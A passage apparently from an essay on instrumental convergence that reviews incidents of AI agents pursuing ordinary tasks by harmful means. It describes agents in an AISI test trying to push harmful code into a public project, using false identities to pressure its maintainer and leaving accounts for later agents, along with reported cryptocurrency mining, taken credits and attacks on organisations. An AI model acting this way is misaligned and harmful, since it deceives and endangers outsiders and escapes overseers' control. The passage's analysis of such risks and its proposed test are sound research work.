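METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. They covered only the days up to 13 July. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

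### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Two weeks after the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its own test systems. It had been asking agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in a single run out of 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the attempts caused harm outside the test, but it says that several came close to doing so.

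According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its challenge. It sought other people's access and trust, which are resources in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's broad sense because they make new actions possible. Some of what it gained outlasted the run. One agent left accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. It is unclear whether any of the agents would have stopped on their own, because AISI shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

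Several features of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and had given the agents open internet access. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

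The agent may also have thought that the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise. AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed. If the agent did think so, it was less willing to harm people than it appears, but its mistake would hardly have made the maintainer safer.

An agent that a team at Alibaba was training reportedly diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. The agent was probably ROME, a model that *Let It Flow* (2025) describes as trained partly by reinforcement learning for multi-step work such as planning trips. Of all the incidents, this would be the closest to the textbook case of instrumental convergence. But the report alone doesn't establish whether the mining served the agent's task, was prompted by something it had read, or went on for its own sake, and the difference matters a great deal.

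### Harmful means and ordinary ends

Some present systems will use harmful means to reach an ordinary goal. They have taken credits from colleagues in simulations and attacked real organisations to pass tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

In most of the worst cases, the agent couldn't finish its task honestly or believed that it couldn't. Developers can fix a broken exercise, but impossible requests are common in ordinary work, where managers set deadlines that nobody can meet and budgets that don't cover the job. An agent that behaves well only when it can finish its task honestly will therefore behave badly fairly often.

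No case here shows an AI accumulating resources without limit at the expense of human life, and none clearly shows an AI that kept taking from others after its task no longer required it. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because hardly any of the tests could have revealed a lack of it. The office tasks had a definite end and offered little worth hoarding, and the incidents ended when somebody stopped the agents or their runs expired.

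Researchers could test this by giving an agent a task that it finishes early, leaving it running with access to another team's credits or computers, and counting what it takes afterwards. An agent that took 500 credits to cover a shortfall of 500 and then left the rest alone for a week would behave very differently from the machine in Bostrom's argument. If it kept taking credits, the amount it took each day would show whether its demand was levelling off.
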